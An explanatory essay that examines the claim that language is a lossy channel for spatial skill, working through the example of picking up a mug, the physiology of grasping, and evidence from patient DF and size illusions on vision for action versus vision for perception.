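# Why spatial skill is hard to put into words, and what is lost when description replaces doing

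## The claim about picking up a mug

Anyone who has just lifted a mug of coffee can say, "I picked it up by the handle." That is true and enough for most listeners, but nobody could learn to grasp from it because it leaves out how far the hand opened on the way, where each finger landed and how hard the fingers squeezed. Even the person who lifted the mug would struggle to describe these details if asked.

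Picking up a mug is a sensorimotor skill, as are catching, pouring and parking a car. In such skills, people continuously adjust their movements to what they see, feel and sense from their own bodies. A narration is a verbal account of such an action, given during it, after it or in place of it. Philosophers have been interested in the difference between doing and describing since at least the 1940s, when Gilbert Ryle separated knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. Michael Polanyi later wrote about tacit knowledge, which people use but do not, or cannot, state. More recently, people who build artificial intelligence have taken up the subject, and some of them conclude more broadly that language conveys only part of what humans understand.

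### Li, Johnson and Hebert on the mug

A recent version of the argument comes from Latent Space's *After LLMs* (November 2025), a podcast conversation with the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Justin Johnson. Li is a Stanford professor who built ImageNet, a large collection of images that helped to start modern AI, and Johnson is her former doctoral student. They discussed spatial intelligence, which Li defined as the capability to reason about, understand, move in and interact with space. In its summary of the episode, Latent Space wrote that this ability ranges "from picking up a mug to inferring the 3D structure of DNA", and called language "a lossy, low-bandwidth channel" for describing the world.

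Both adjectives come from communications engineering. The bandwidth of a channel is, loosely, how much it can carry per second. A channel is lossy if the receiver cannot fully recover what the sender had. Johnson gave the example of a chatbot, which takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and so loses the font, the line breaks and the arrangement on the page. He added that this may not matter for many purposes, though for some it does. A lossy channel can therefore still deliver everything the receiver needs.

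As she reached for a mug, Li explained that she had to see it and its surroundings, see her own hand, open the hand into a shape that would match the mug, and touch it at the right "affordance point", a place that offers a usable grip. She called all of this "deeply, deeply spatial". One of the hosts then calculated that a person talking for twenty-four hours without a break, at 150 words a minute, would produce about 215,000 tokens. He said the world that person lives in has far more bandwidth, but gave no figure for it. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun had already argued from the low bandwidth of language in 2022. A little later in the conversation, Johnson said that people can narrate what they do in space, "but it's a very lossy channel", and that being in the world differs from trying to describe it.

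The other host asked whether some things aren't easier to grasp in language, pointing out that people had always known in a practical way that things fall, yet it helped enormously when Isaac Newton put gravity into a formal law. Johnson replied that Newton only thought to write down his laws because he had so much bodily experience of the world. Johnson also distinguished building theories from the daily experience of moving through three-dimensional space, and by spatial intelligence he meant the daily experience. On this view, language abstracts away from experience, which makes a law of gravity possible but leaves out the detail.

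Li said people overlook how much spatial ability involves because seeing feels effortless, while learning to speak and write takes visible work, so they take language for the harder achievement. She said perception and spatial ability have been evolving for 540 million years and language for half a million, which she called a generous estimate.

The discovery of DNA's structure is at the other end of the range from picking up a mug, because it doesn't depend on manual dexterity. Li said, while admitting that she was simplifying the story, that Francis Crick and James Watson arrived at the double helix largely by reasoning about molecules and chemical bonds in three dimensions, and that it is "very, very hard to reduce that process into pure language". The result is fairly easy to describe as two strands wound around each other, but on her account the thinking that led to it is hard to put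 into words.

Li's *From Words to Worlds*, an essay from the same autumn, had already given more examples. A driver parks by imagining the narrowing gap between bumper and curb. Someone catches a set of keys thrown across a room, or pours coffee half asleep without looking at the mug. Firefighters in a collapsing building coordinate through signs, posture and instinct built up on the job, for which, Li writes, "there's no linguistic substitute". The historical examples include Watson and Crick again, who moved metal plates and wire around until the base pairs fit, and Eratosthenes, who calculated the Earth's circumference from the angle of a shadow.

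Li makes a stronger claim about the historical cases than she did on the podcast, where she said "very hard" rather than "cannot". She writes that the handling of objects, the visualising and the spatial reasoning in these cases cannot "be captured in text alone". But it is not obvious what the text fails to capture. Li tells the Eratosthenes story in one sentence, including the seven-degree angle, and a reader with some geometry can follow the method from there. If something is missing, it may be the experience of seeing the shadow as one side of a triangle.

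She cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that "the limits of my language mean the limits of my world", says that she is no philosopher, and answers only that "at least for AI, there is more than just words". This is her most quotable line, and the words "at least for AI" are easy to leave out when quoting it. Most of the essay is about what AI models could not yet do with space, but she also makes a claim about people when she calls spatial intelligence the scaffolding on which human cognition rests.

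The mug example appeared again in June 2026, in the Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a roboticist for more than four decades, said that chatbots cannot pick up a coffee mug. The task involves the geometry of the world, the dynamics of the moving hand and the physical contact with the cup, which he said is "much more complex than just predicting the next word in a sentence". He also gave the example of a person who wakes up with a sore knee and walks a little differently that morning without having to think about it. Hebert's comparison is easy to confuse with Johnson's because both involve a mug, but Hebert was comparing two tasks, grasping and predicting words, while Johnson was comparing an action with a description of it.

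Li and Johnson, the argument's best-known recent advocates, gain if people believe that language is not enough, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. They cofounded World Labs, which makes world models, AI systems that generate or simulate environments and predict how they change. Its first product, Marble, turns text, images or video into three-dimensional scenes that a user can edit. According to World Labs' *Marble* (2025), it opened to the general public on 12 November 2025, about two weeks before the podcast came out. The chipmaker AMD has since bought the company for $8.2 billion and made Li its chief scientist, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

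Li and Johnson still see a role for language, however. Li called spatial intelligence "complementary to language intelligence" and expected the two kinds of model to work together in many uses. Johnson thought a model built on vision alone would be an interesting academic exercise but doubted it would be practically useful, since people want to talk to the systems they use. Consistent with this, the company's newer model works on text, images, video and 3D together (World Labs, *Atlas*, 2026).

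### The argument in five steps

Neither Li nor Johnson set out a formal argument. They were talking on a podcast, and the essay is a manifesto for a research programme. Still, their remarks and Hebert's suggest one, with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Skilled action uses information that the agent cannot report.
2. Spatial words are too coarse for what people perceive.
3. Speech is too narrow a channel to make up the difference.
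4. The part that goes missing is the part that doing requires.
5. So language carries only part of human understanding.

The argument needs both premise 2 and premise 3, because the listener gets too little information only when the words are coarse and there is no time for more of them. Coarse words would do little harm if a speaker could keep adding to them, as someone does when guiding a driver into a tight space with "left a bit, a bit more, stop". Having time for only a few words would also do little harm if every word were exact.

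Premise 1 does not depend on the other premises. If the person holding the mug has no access to how hard their fingers are pressing, a richer vocabulary and a whole day to talk would not help them describe it. The argument for this premise relies on examples of ease, such as Hebert's knee or the coffee poured half asleep.

The argument includes premise 4 because of the point about fonts and line breaks. Every description leaves something out, and usually nobody minds. The argument matters only if the omitted part is something a person needs in order to act.

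Line 5, the conclusion, introduces the word "understanding". The first four lines are about action, perception, speech and loss. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject 5 by arguing that finger pressure is part of a skill and not part of what anybody understands about mugs. A defender of the argument would reply that this limit on understanding is suspiciously convenient, since a person who had never handled anything would surely fail to understand something about mugs. The conclusion could mean only that some of what people understand never gets put into words, which few would deny. It could also mean that the missing part is large, or so basic that whatever does get put into words means little without it. Li's image of scaffolding suggests this stronger reading.

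### Three ways of being hard to put into words

Ineffability is the technical term for the difficulty or impossibility of putting an experience into words. It can be a matter of degree ("very hard to reduce") or of principle ("cannot be captured"). The everyday phrase "hard to put into words" also covers three different problems, and describing how to pick up a mug involves all three.

Sometimes people can't report the information they use. Someone asked how wide open their hand was halfway to the mug will probably have to guess. Their nervous system used that information to control the opening, but not in a form they could consult. This is the problem in premise 1, and an experimenter can look for it by measuring what the hand did and comparing that with what the person says.

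Sometimes a language has no word for something a person can see clearly. A person may be able to pick a handle out from a shelf of similar ones by its exact curve, but English has no name for that curve, and "rounded" fits thousands of handles. Researchers use the term codability for how briefly and consistently speakers of a language name an experience, and this curve has low codability. This is the problem in premise 2, but people can get around it by coining a word, comparing the handle to an ear, pointing at it, or using numbers. Li touched on numbers when she contrasted Marble, where a user can place a virtual camera precisely, with tools where "you cannot say pan sixty three degrees to the north". That phrase is short and exact, and a human camera operator with a compass could follow it, but the tools she was describing could not.

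Sometimes the account would take too long. Suppose a sensor glove records twenty joint angles a hundred times a second. One second of reaching then produces 2,000 numbers. All are available and each has a name, but reading them aloud at 150 words a minute would take more than thirteen minutes, even if each number counted as one word. This is the problem in premise 3, and it is always a matter of degree. A slower action, a faster means of communication or a listener who needs fewer of the numbers would each reduce it.

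An example of one of these problems is not necessarily an example of the others. The firefighters may be unable to put their shared instinct into words, or they may be able to explain it at length when they have time and are not fighting a fire.

### Doing, narrating, instructing and understanding

The argument also slides between four activities, each with its own test of success.

Doing means picking up the mug, and it succeeds when the mug is in the hand. Narrating succeeds when a listener knows what happened, so "I picked it up by the handle" is a fine narration for a listener who has hands and is familiar with mugs. Instructing aims to change what someone else can do, so it is tested later, when the learner tries. The advice "pick it up by the handle" would help a guest who keeps burning her fingers on the side of the cup, but not somebody who cannot yet grasp.

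Understanding is the vaguest of the four. It might mean predicting that a full mug will be heavier than an empty one, explaining why the handle stays cool, or seeing at a glance that a mug near the edge of a table could fall. People show some of this in what they say and some in what they do. Toddlers can pick up cups well before they can explain how, and sports commentators describe vaults they could not perform.

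The remarks about the mug concern several of these activities. Johnson's "lossy channel" is about narrating, and the complaint that nobody could learn to grasp from a sentence is about instructing. Hebert's chatbot fails at doing, but the conclusion of the argument is about understanding. A claim about one activity needs further argument before it supports a claim about another. For example, a woman with both hands in plaster cannot pick up a mug, but nobody infers that she fails to understand mugs. Unlike a chatbot, though, she spent years picking them up before that.

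## What the hand does in picking up a mug

Whether people can report the information they use in a grasp depends on what that information is, and physiologists have measured a good deal of it. They usually study a simplified grasp, with a seated person lifting a small object between the thumb and index finger. Lifting a mug by its handle is more complicated, because one or two fingers go through the loop and carry part of the weight, and the mug tends to tip. But the events happen in much the same order.

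### Reaching and opening the hand

The eyes reach an object before the hand does. In one laboratory task, people picked up a bar, moved it around an obstacle and pressed a switch with it. Nine out of ten of their fixations landed near a few places that mattered to the task, such as where they would grip the bar. Their gaze moved to the next place at about the moment contact was due at the current one. Beginners at a new manual task follow their hands with their eyes, but stop doing so as they improve.

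The person also has to choose where to place the digits on the mug. According to Smeets, van der Kooij and Brenner's *A review of grasping as the movements of digits in space* (2019), this depends on whether the digits can press without sliding, how much the object will twist, whether the hand will block the view, how comfortable the posture is and what the person means to do next. Recent experience also has an effect. In one experiment the review describes, people looked at a cylinder with an oval base and grasped a round one two seconds later. The oval cylinder still influenced the angle of their hands.

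In 1981 the French neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod filmed reaching hands at high speed. As the arm carries the hand towards an object, the fingers open, then start to close before they touch it. Smeets and Brenner (1998), in *A new view on grasping*, give the two most consistent findings from such studies. The widest opening grows by about 0.8 cm for every extra centimetre of object width, and it comes 60 to 80 per cent of the way through the movement. So a person reaching for the body of an 8 cm mug opens the hand about 1.6 cm wider than for a 6 cm cup. In a one-second reach, the fingers are closing for the last 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Jeannerod also found that when the object's size changed unexpectedly during the reach, people reshaped their hands to match.

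Jeannerod thought the brain controlled two things separately, using the object's position to move the arm and its size to open the hand. Smeets and Brenner disagree. They propose that the thumb and finger each travel to their own point on the object, curving to meet the surface roughly head-on, and that the hand's opening is just the gap between them. Later results count against Jeannerod's original version. The widest opening increases by about 5 mm when an object is 30 mm across instead of 20 mm, as he would expect, but it increases just as much when the object is 40 cm away instead of 20 cm. People who practised tapping through prisms, which shift the apparent position of things, learned a separate correction for each digit, and each digit kept its own correction when they later grasped an object. Smeets and colleagues regard this as the most direct support for their view.

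The dispute matters for describing the movement because someone who says "I opened my hand to about eleven centimetres" may be right about the distance but be naming a quantity that the nervous system never set.

### Touching, squeezing and lifting

About 2,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres serve each fingertip. Some fire when the skin changes shape quickly, as it does at first contact, and others keep firing for as long as a steady force lasts. Others respond to stretching of the skin, and some with deeper endings respond to vibration, including the tiny jolt when an object leaves the table. Together they quickly signal when and where contact happened, the direction of the force, the curve of the surface and how slippery it is. By one estimate, the order in which fibres first fire is enough to distinguish one curve from another after as few as five have fired.

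Johansson and Westling (1984), in *Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control*, measured what people do with these signals. Nine volunteers each lifted an object 32 to 48 times, raising it about two centimetres off a table, holding it for ten seconds and putting it back. The object usually weighed 400 g. The experimenters kept switching the surfaces under the digits between sandpaper, suede and silk, in light too dim for the volunteers to tell them apart by eye. Gauges recorded the grip force, which squeezes the object, and the load force, which pulls it upwards.

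For about 0.08 seconds after both digits had touched the object, the volunteers squeezed but hardly lifted. Then grip force and load force rose together, in nearly constant proportion, until the load force exceeded the object's weight and it left the table. With a heavier object, both forces rose for longer, but the proportion barely changed. With a more slippery surface, the volunteers squeezed harder for the same amount of lift. They began to adjust about a tenth of a second after contact and had mostly finished before the object moved. When they washed their hands, which made the skin less adhesive, they changed their grip on the same material, so they were responding to friction and not just to texture.

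Friction sets a minimum for the grip. Take an empty mug of 350 g, which weighs 3.4 newtons (N), and suppose a person holds it by its sides between the thumb and one finger. Each digit has to support half the weight. The most that friction can support at each digit is the grip force multiplied by the coefficient of friction, a number that is lower for more slippery contacts. The smallest grip force that will hold the mug is therefore:

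minimum grip force = weight ÷ (2 × coefficient of friction)

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each digit must press with at least 3.4 N. If the mug is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.25, each must press with at least 6.9 N. But according to *The influence of visual and haptic material information on early grasping force*, friction at low contact forces is highest when the skin is moderately moist, and lower when it is very dry or very wet.

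People squeeze somewhat harder than the minimum, but published figures for this safety margin differ. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* puts it at 10 to 20 per cent of the minimum, which means a grip of 3.8 to 4.1 N for the dry mug. *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* puts it at 20 to 50 per cent of the force people actually use, which means a grip of 4.3 to 6.9 N. The different baselines explain only part of the gap. Johansson and Westling found that the margin varied from person to person. Their volunteers kept to it without knowing any formula, and the experimenters had asked them to attend to the timing and the position of the object, not to how hard they were gripping.

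Sometimes a volunteer gripped too weakly and the object began to slip. An accelerometer picked up the vibration, and 60 to 80 milliseconds later the volunteer either lifted less quickly or squeezed harder, changing the balance of the two forces. The new balance then lasted for the rest of the lift. Johansson and Westling write that the volunteers rarely noticed these slips, and that the corrections came too soon to be deliberate. This is good evidence for premise 1, that skilled action uses information the agent cannot report. But they mention what the volunteers noticed only in passing, and they designed the experiment to measure forces, not awareness.

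In a later study, *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, people holding an object gripped harder when it became more slippery, even though it had not moved in their grip. They were probably responding to small areas of fingertip skin that had begun to slide. When the object became less slippery, they did not systematically change their grip, so they kept squeezing harder than they needed to.

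### Expecting the weight

A correction that takes a tenth of a second is too slow to control a lift by itself, so people depend on prediction. Touch can't indicate a mug's weight until the mug leaves the table. Before then, the nervous system sets the force based on experience with the same mug, or on what things of that size and kind usually weigh. It also predicts when the hand will feel the mug lift off.

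Researchers can reveal the prediction by causing it to be wrong. In one experiment, a volunteer lifted an 800 g object and then, expecting the same weight again, one of 200 g. The jolt came early and triggered a correction, but only after about 100 milliseconds, when the object was already rising faster and higher than the volunteer had intended. The same thing happens when someone picks up an empty milk carton thinking it is full. In another trial, the volunteer expected 400 g and the object weighed 800 g. The jolt did not come when expected, and the volunteer slowly added force until the object lifted. The nervous system can respond to a missing signal only if it has predicted one. People often correct the force for the next lift after a single error.

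The same kind of memory helps people match their grip to an object's friction. At the start of each lift, Johansson and Westling's volunteers squeezed as if the surface were the same as in the previous trial, then adjusted once they had felt the new one. The memory also carries over from one hand to the other. Two volunteers with numbed fingers on the right hand lifted an object with each hand in turn. The right hand always gripped sandpaper, but the volunteers squeezed harder with it when the left hand had just lifted something more slippery.

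### Lifting without feeling

Three of the volunteers also lifted the object with their right thumb and index finger completely numb. Grip and load force still rose together, so that pattern doesn't require continuous feedback from the skin. But the volunteers could no longer match their grip to the surface. They squeezed for up to a second before they started to lift, and by then were typically gripping five times as hard as usual. Even so, they usually failed at first with silk. Their fingers slid up the object while it stayed on the table, and no automatic correction followed.

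They solved the problem deliberately, by paying attention to how firmly they were gripping and squeezing harder on the next attempt, which succeeded. After that they kept up the stronger grip, apparently without further effort, even on sandpaper, where they didn't need it. Other people did worse in an experiment cited in *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019), where seven out of ten participants dropped an object while their fingerpads were numb. Robots have a similar difficulty, and an MIT professor quoted in *Physical AI's next hurdle is not walking, but grasping* (Liao, 2026) considers touch, force and real-world control the central challenge for them.

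Ian Waterman has lived without these signals since he was nineteen, when he lost the large nerve fibres that carry touch and body sense from below the neck. His muscles and the nerves that drive them work normally, and he still feels pain and temperature, but he has no sense of where his hand is unless he looks at it. He relearned to move by watching his movements closely. He has told researchers that in the early years he kept grasping simple by using mainly his thumb and index finger, sometimes with the middle finger as well.

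Miall and colleagues tested Waterman, whom they call IW, at 61, along with two other people who had the same kind of loss. These three and six healthy people lifted twenty objects, including a pencil, glass cylinders, balls and foam blocks. The healthy people adjusted how wide they opened their hand as they approached an object. Waterman opened his early and held it nearly constant for much of the reach, which may have given him more room for error. When he held things, he often folded his ring and little fingers into his palm, which left him fewer digits to control. To pick up a pencil for writing, he pressed on the tip with his other index finger so that the shaft rose off the table.

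Waterman rated only two of eighteen everyday manual tasks as difficult, but said that doing most of them "the normal way" would be difficult or impossible. His method depends on sight, and he has trouble controlling his fingers when an object hides them. A man known as GO, who had lost most of the feeling in his hands, could tap his fingers and outline shapes in the air. But *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* reports that he could no longer do either after about thirty seconds without vision.

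Waterman's case bears on premise 1. He can explain a good deal about how he picks things up because he had to work it out, but the skill he explains is a replacement for the one he lost. A healthy person who listened to him would learn how he does it, but not how their own hand corrects a slip.

### Many joints, few main patterns

Waterman folds two fingers away, which leaves him less to control. Healthy people's hands are also simpler than they look, because the twenty joint angles recorded by the sensor glove imagined earlier do not change independently. Anyone who tries to curl the little finger alone, for example, will probably find that the ring finger curls too. Researchers call a pattern in which several joints move together a synergy, and in the late 1990s Marco Santello and colleagues described hand postures in these terms.

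The method is to record the joint angles in many different grasps and find the combination of angles that varies most from one grasp to another. The next step is to find the combination that accounts for most of the variation still left over, and so on. An approximate description of any posture then needs only a few numbers:

posture ≈ average posture + a × pattern 1 + b × pattern 2

Pattern 1 might be the whole hand closing, and *a* would then be how far it has closed. A few main patterns cover most of the differences between grasps, and the others add finer detail.

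Smeets and colleagues argue against the idea that the brain controls the hand by choosing from a short list of muscle patterns, or synergies. People come close to the best possible movement in many different tasks, and a fixed set of patterns should sometimes make that movement impossible. People's handwriting also keeps many of its characteristics when they write with a different part of the body, where the same muscle patterns would be no use. Synergies can still be a good summary of the shapes that hands take, even if the brain doesn't use them for control.

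A grasp can be partly described by naming its posture. One classification cited by Miall and colleagues sorts human grasps into 33 postures, some of which have names, such as the "tripod" of thumb, index and middle fingers around a pencil. Someone who knows the names can picture the shape of the hand fairly well from one word, but can't tell from it how hard the digits press or when.

### How handling affects the look of a mug

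Grasping may also influence how similar two mugs seem. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Object Space is Embodied*, showed twelve students photographs of mugs, three at a time, and asked which was least like the other two. From 6,275 choices they worked out how similar people found each pair among 22 mugs. Another nineteen students answered questions about how they would handle each mug, such as which parts of the hand would press on it. The answers covered the grips each mug allows and its position relative to the person, including which way the palm would have to face.

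These handling features accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in judged similarity. Visual features, taken from an image-recognition network called AlexNet, accounted for 17 per cent, with little overlap between the two. When the researchers repeated the study with wooden-looking blocks that nobody had used before, handling features accounted for 42 per cent and visual features for 7 per cent. The students judging similarity had not been told to think about grasping.

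Xu and colleagues conclude that people represent objects partly by what they could do with them, but appearance alone could explain some of the result. The mugs tended to group by camera angle and by whether the handle pointed left or right, both of which are visible in a photograph. AlexNet is trained to recognise a mug whichever way it faces, so it could easily have failed to capture such visual differences. Nobody in the study touched a mug, and the people comparing them only pressed a key, so we don't know whether they would have mentioned handles or grips if asked for their reasons.

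### What the person lifting could report

Someone asked how they had just lifted a mug could say where it was, which hand they used and whether they took it by the handle. They could probably also say which fingers touched it. The nineteen students answered questions about finger contact in great detail, but the grasps were imagined, and nobody checked the answers against real ones. Someone whose mug turned out to be empty would very likely mention that it came up too fast.

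It is less certain that a person can report the hand's widest opening. They could offer a figure, but might work it out from the size of the mug instead of remembering the hand. A person can even lose the ability to do one of these things, setting the opening or judging the size, and keep the other, as happened with a brain-damaged patient known as DF.

Most people could say whether they were gripping a mug "lightly" or "firmly", though hardly anyone could give the force in newtons. The volunteers with numb fingers could also attend to their grip and strengthen it. In ordinary lifting, people seem not to report grip force largely because they have no reason to attend to it.

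The remaining details are the proportion between grip and load, the predicted moment of lift-off, and the corrections made within a tenth of a second of a slip. Premise 1 seems right about these, though mostly by inference, since the experimenters measured volunteers' hands and seldom asked them what they noticed. The limit is on what the person lifting can report, and the details can still be put into words. Johansson and Westling stated the rule for the minimum grip in a single sentence, after using gauges inside the object to record forces that their volunteers had no need to think about.

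## Vision that guides action and vision that can be reported

Unlike the researchers who studied lifting, vision researchers have often measured how a person acts on an object and then asked the same person to say or show what it looks like. If the person's hand responds to a feature the person can't report, premise 1 is true of that feature. The best-known case is DF, who could no longer judge an object's size but could still open her hand to suit it.

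### Patient DF

In 1988, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed DF, a 34-year-old woman, while she was showering. When she came out of a coma, she could not recognise common objects, her husband or her friends by sight. She could still see colours and textures and recognise things by touch, but she could not tell a triangle from a circle by looking. Neurologists call this condition visual form agnosia.

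People who spent time with her noticed how well she handled objects. When an examiner held up a pencil, she could not say which way it was pointing, but she turned her hand correctly as she reached for it. She could also walk through a cluttered room. These observations led the psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale to test her formally.

In one test, they set a large slot at various angles in an upright disc. DF's attempts to describe the angle had little or no relation to the real one, according to *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, a later review. But she easily put her hand or a card through the slot from an arm's length away, and video recordings showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it moved. In *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) also asked her to keep her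 arm still and turn the card to match the slot. She couldn't, though she could put the same card through the slot accurately.

This matching task needs no words, so DF's failure to show the slot's angle means that her problem was not one of language. If she had only failed to describe the slot, her vocabulary might have been to blame.

To test DF's vision for size, the researchers used blocks that differ in width and length but have the same surface area, such as a 5 by 5 cm square and a 2.5 by 10 cm rectangle, so nobody can tell them apart by overall size or brightness. DF could not distinguish a square block from an oblong one, and could not show a block's width by holding her finger and thumb that far apart. But when she reached out to pick up a block, her hand opened wider for wider blocks before she touched them.

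Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, compared results from two decades of these tests. They used a slope:

slope = change in the gap between finger and thumb ÷ change in the width of the block

A slope of 1 means the gap widens by as much as the block does, and a slope of 0 means the gap doesn't depend on the block's width. When DF tried to show a block's width, her slope was essentially zero, while healthy people's estimates were almost perfect. When she grasped the blocks, her slope was well above zero, though somewhat shallower than healthy people's.

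If the researchers showed her a block, took it away and asked her two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up, her hand no longer opened to fit it. Healthy people can still do this after thirty seconds. She still remembered the sizes of familiar objects, because she opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry. She could also show a size with her fingers, indicating 5 cm with her eyes closed as accurately as anyone else. Whitwell and his co-authors conclude that she had no memory of the block's shape because she had never consciously seen it.

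### Two visual pathways

Goodale and Milner explained DF's case by proposing that the brain has two visual systems. Ten years earlier, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin had described two routes in the monkey brain, both starting from the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. The ventral stream runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs up to the back of the parietal lobe. Ungerleider and Mishkin thought the ventral stream dealt with what an object is and the dorsal stream with where it is.

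But some cells in the dorsal stream did not fit this division. *One brain* (Goodale and Milner, 2006) describes how a Japanese team led by Hideo Sakata found cells that were active when a monkey grasped an object and that responded to the object's shape and size. A system that processed only location would not need such cells. Goodale and Milner therefore proposed that both streams process shape and location, but for different purposes. The ventral stream allows people to recognise things, remember them and think about them later. The dorsal stream guides movements as they happen and keeps no visual memory.

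Brain scans of DF largely fit this account. In healthy people, part of the ventral stream responds more to line drawings of objects than to scrambled versions of them. In DF, that part was badly damaged, and the rest of her ventral stream responded no more to the drawings than to the scrambled versions. But when she grasped objects in the scanner, the front of her dorsal stream was active, as it is in healthy people.

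If Goodale and Milner are right, a strong form of premise 1 is true. People describing a mug they have just picked up would be using a different visual system from the one that guided their hand. Goodale and Milner write that "what we are consciously seeing is not what is in direct control" of such actions, and say people find this the hardest part of their theory to accept.

### Optic ataxia

People with optic ataxia seem to have the opposite problem from DF. The theory depends on such patients because DF's case alone could mean only that grasping is easier than judging and so survives more damage. The Hungarian neurologist Rudolph Bálint introduced the term optic ataxia in 1909 for a man with damage to both parietal lobes. The man had trouble pointing at or grasping objects he saw, but could easily touch any part of his own body that the examiner had touched. Later patients also failed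 to turn the wrist or shape the hand to suit an object, though many could say where it was and what it looked like. One of them, RV, could tell irregular shapes apart by sight but put her fingers in the wrong places when she picked them up (Goodale, 1994). DF could not tell the same kind of shapes apart, but she placed her fingers on them well.

A delay made DF's grasp worse but improved the grasp of patients with optic ataxia. After a delay of a few seconds, these patients opened their hands to suit a remembered object as well as healthy people did. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the object for one of a different size during the delay. The patients opened their hands to suit the object they had seen earlier, even though the new one was in plain view.

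DF's dorsal stream is also damaged, however, so she is not the exact opposite of these patients, and the damage has grown since her first scan. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, point out that she reaches and grasps poorly when the target is off to one side of where she is looking, which is also typical of optic ataxia. Whitwell and his co-authors agree and attribute these problems to the dorsal damage. Another team compared her earlier results with those of twenty healthy people her age. Her grip on the blocks was within the normal range, but she posted the card slightly less well and chose less stable places to put her fingers on irregular shapes. She was still far better at acting on objects than at judging them.

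### Did DF rely on touch?

Thomas Schenk suggested in 2012 that DF's grasping depended on touch. When she picked up a block, her fingers felt how wide it was, and she could use that to correct her next attempt. When she only estimated a width, she got no such feedback. To test this, Schenk had her reach for cylinders she saw in a mirror. When there was a real cylinder behind the mirror, where the reflected one appeared to be, she grasped well. When nothing was there and her fingers closed on air, her grip no longer had any relation to the cylinder's size.

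Goodale and Milner's group replied that reaching for something that is never there is a kind of mime, and DF could not mime a grasp for an object she had just been shown. In *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, Whitwell, Milner and colleagues repeated the test with a cylinder always behind the mirror. Its width stayed the same while the width of the one in the mirror varied. DF could now feel that she had reached something, but she could not learn the size of what she saw by touch. Her hand still opened to suit the cylinder in the mirror, about as well as healthy people's did. In another test, they let her handle each object just after she had estimated its width, and her estimates did not improve.

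These results seem to refute Schenk's claim that DF got the size from touch. But he was right that touch matters, because she needed to make contact with something at the end of the reach. Goodale and Milner's group changed their theory to include this.

### Did posting the card depend on the slot's angle?

The card test may be weaker evidence than it looks. People asked to match an angle do better with vertical and horizontal lines than with slanted ones, which psychologists call the oblique effect. In *Card posting does not rely on visual orientation* (2021), Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues found the effect when healthy volunteers turned a card to match a slot, but not when they posted it. Their posting errors depended mainly on how far and how uncomfortably they had to twist their hands.

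The bias was also absent when Hesse and colleagues made volunteers wait one second before posting. Goodale and Milner could explain its absence in immediate posting by saying that the dorsal stream is free of the bias. But on their theory, a person who acts from memory has to use the ventral stream, so the bias should appear after a delay. Hesse and colleagues conclude that people post a card by keeping its edges clear of the slot's edges, which requires the distances between the card and the slot but not the slot's angle.

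If so, DF's success at posting does not show that she used an angle she couldn't report. She may have used distances from her hand, and there is evidence that she can report those. *Sharing the World* describes an experiment of Schenk's in which she could say which of two dots was nearer to her finger, but had trouble saying which was nearer to a cross. On this view, she can judge where things are in relation to herself but not in relation to one another.

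The same explanation might work for the blocks. If Smeets and Brenner are right that each digit heads for its own point, grasping a block requires locating two points, not judging its width. DF could then grasp a block by locating each edge in relation to her hand, yet be unable to report its width because that requires relating the edges to each other. This would account for her failure without assuming two visual systems, but it would have to explain why she couldn't work out the width from the two positions.

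### Illusions of size

Because DF's brain damage is so widespread, researchers also looked for a split between action and perception in healthy people. Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale reported one in 1995, using the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc looks bigger when small circles surround it and smaller when large circles do. They found that the illusion changed people's judgements of the disc's size but had little effect on how wide they opened their hands to pick it up. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* points out that the effect on grip in the original data was about 65 per cent of the effect on judgement, although many writers have cited the study as proof that the illusion affects perception but not action.

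Even that difference may come from the method. Aglioti and colleagues showed people two discs side by side, one surrounded by small circles and the other by large ones. People judging the discs compared the two, which makes the illusion about 50 per cent stronger than judging each disc separately. But people grasping a disc dealt with only one of them.

Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, tested 144 people in four laboratories and showed them one disc at a time. Reviewers had approved the methods and the predictions before the researchers collected any data. Volunteers judged the discs in three ways and also grasped them. Some of these responses exaggerate real differences in size. When people showed a disc's size with finger and thumb without seeing their hand, for example, an extra millimetre of disc added 1.6 mm to the gap. The researchers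 therefore corrected each result:

corrected illusion effect = measured illusion effect ÷ slope of the response

On average, people opened their hands to 69.1 mm for a disc among small circles and 68.0 mm for the same disc among large ones. After the correction, the illusion affected grasping about as much as it affected judgement. In a second test, the researchers gave each person two discs that looked equal among their circles but differed in real size by about 4 per cent on average. People opened their hands about equally wide for both.

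Goodale and others had proposed an alternative explanation for such results, that people treat the surrounding circles as obstacles and adjust their fingers to avoid them. If so, the grip should depend on the size of the gap around the disc, not the size of the circles. Kopiske and colleagues varied the two separately and found that the grip followed the size of the circles, as the illusion predicts.

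The dispute continued with *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, 2023), which returned to showing two discs at once and tracked the eyes of 24 volunteers. The discs had to differ by 2.6 mm on average to look the same size. When volunteers showed a disc's size with finger and thumb, they followed the illusion, but when they grasped the disc, their hands opened to suit its real size. Gaze did not explain the difference, since they looked at the chosen disc for longer when estimating its size than when grasping it. Neither study came from a neutral team, since Kopiske's co-authors included Schenk and Hesse, both critics of the two-pathway theory, and Whitwell's included Goodale. Kopiske's 2016 study is the better evidence on this illusion because it was much larger and its predictions were fixed in advance.

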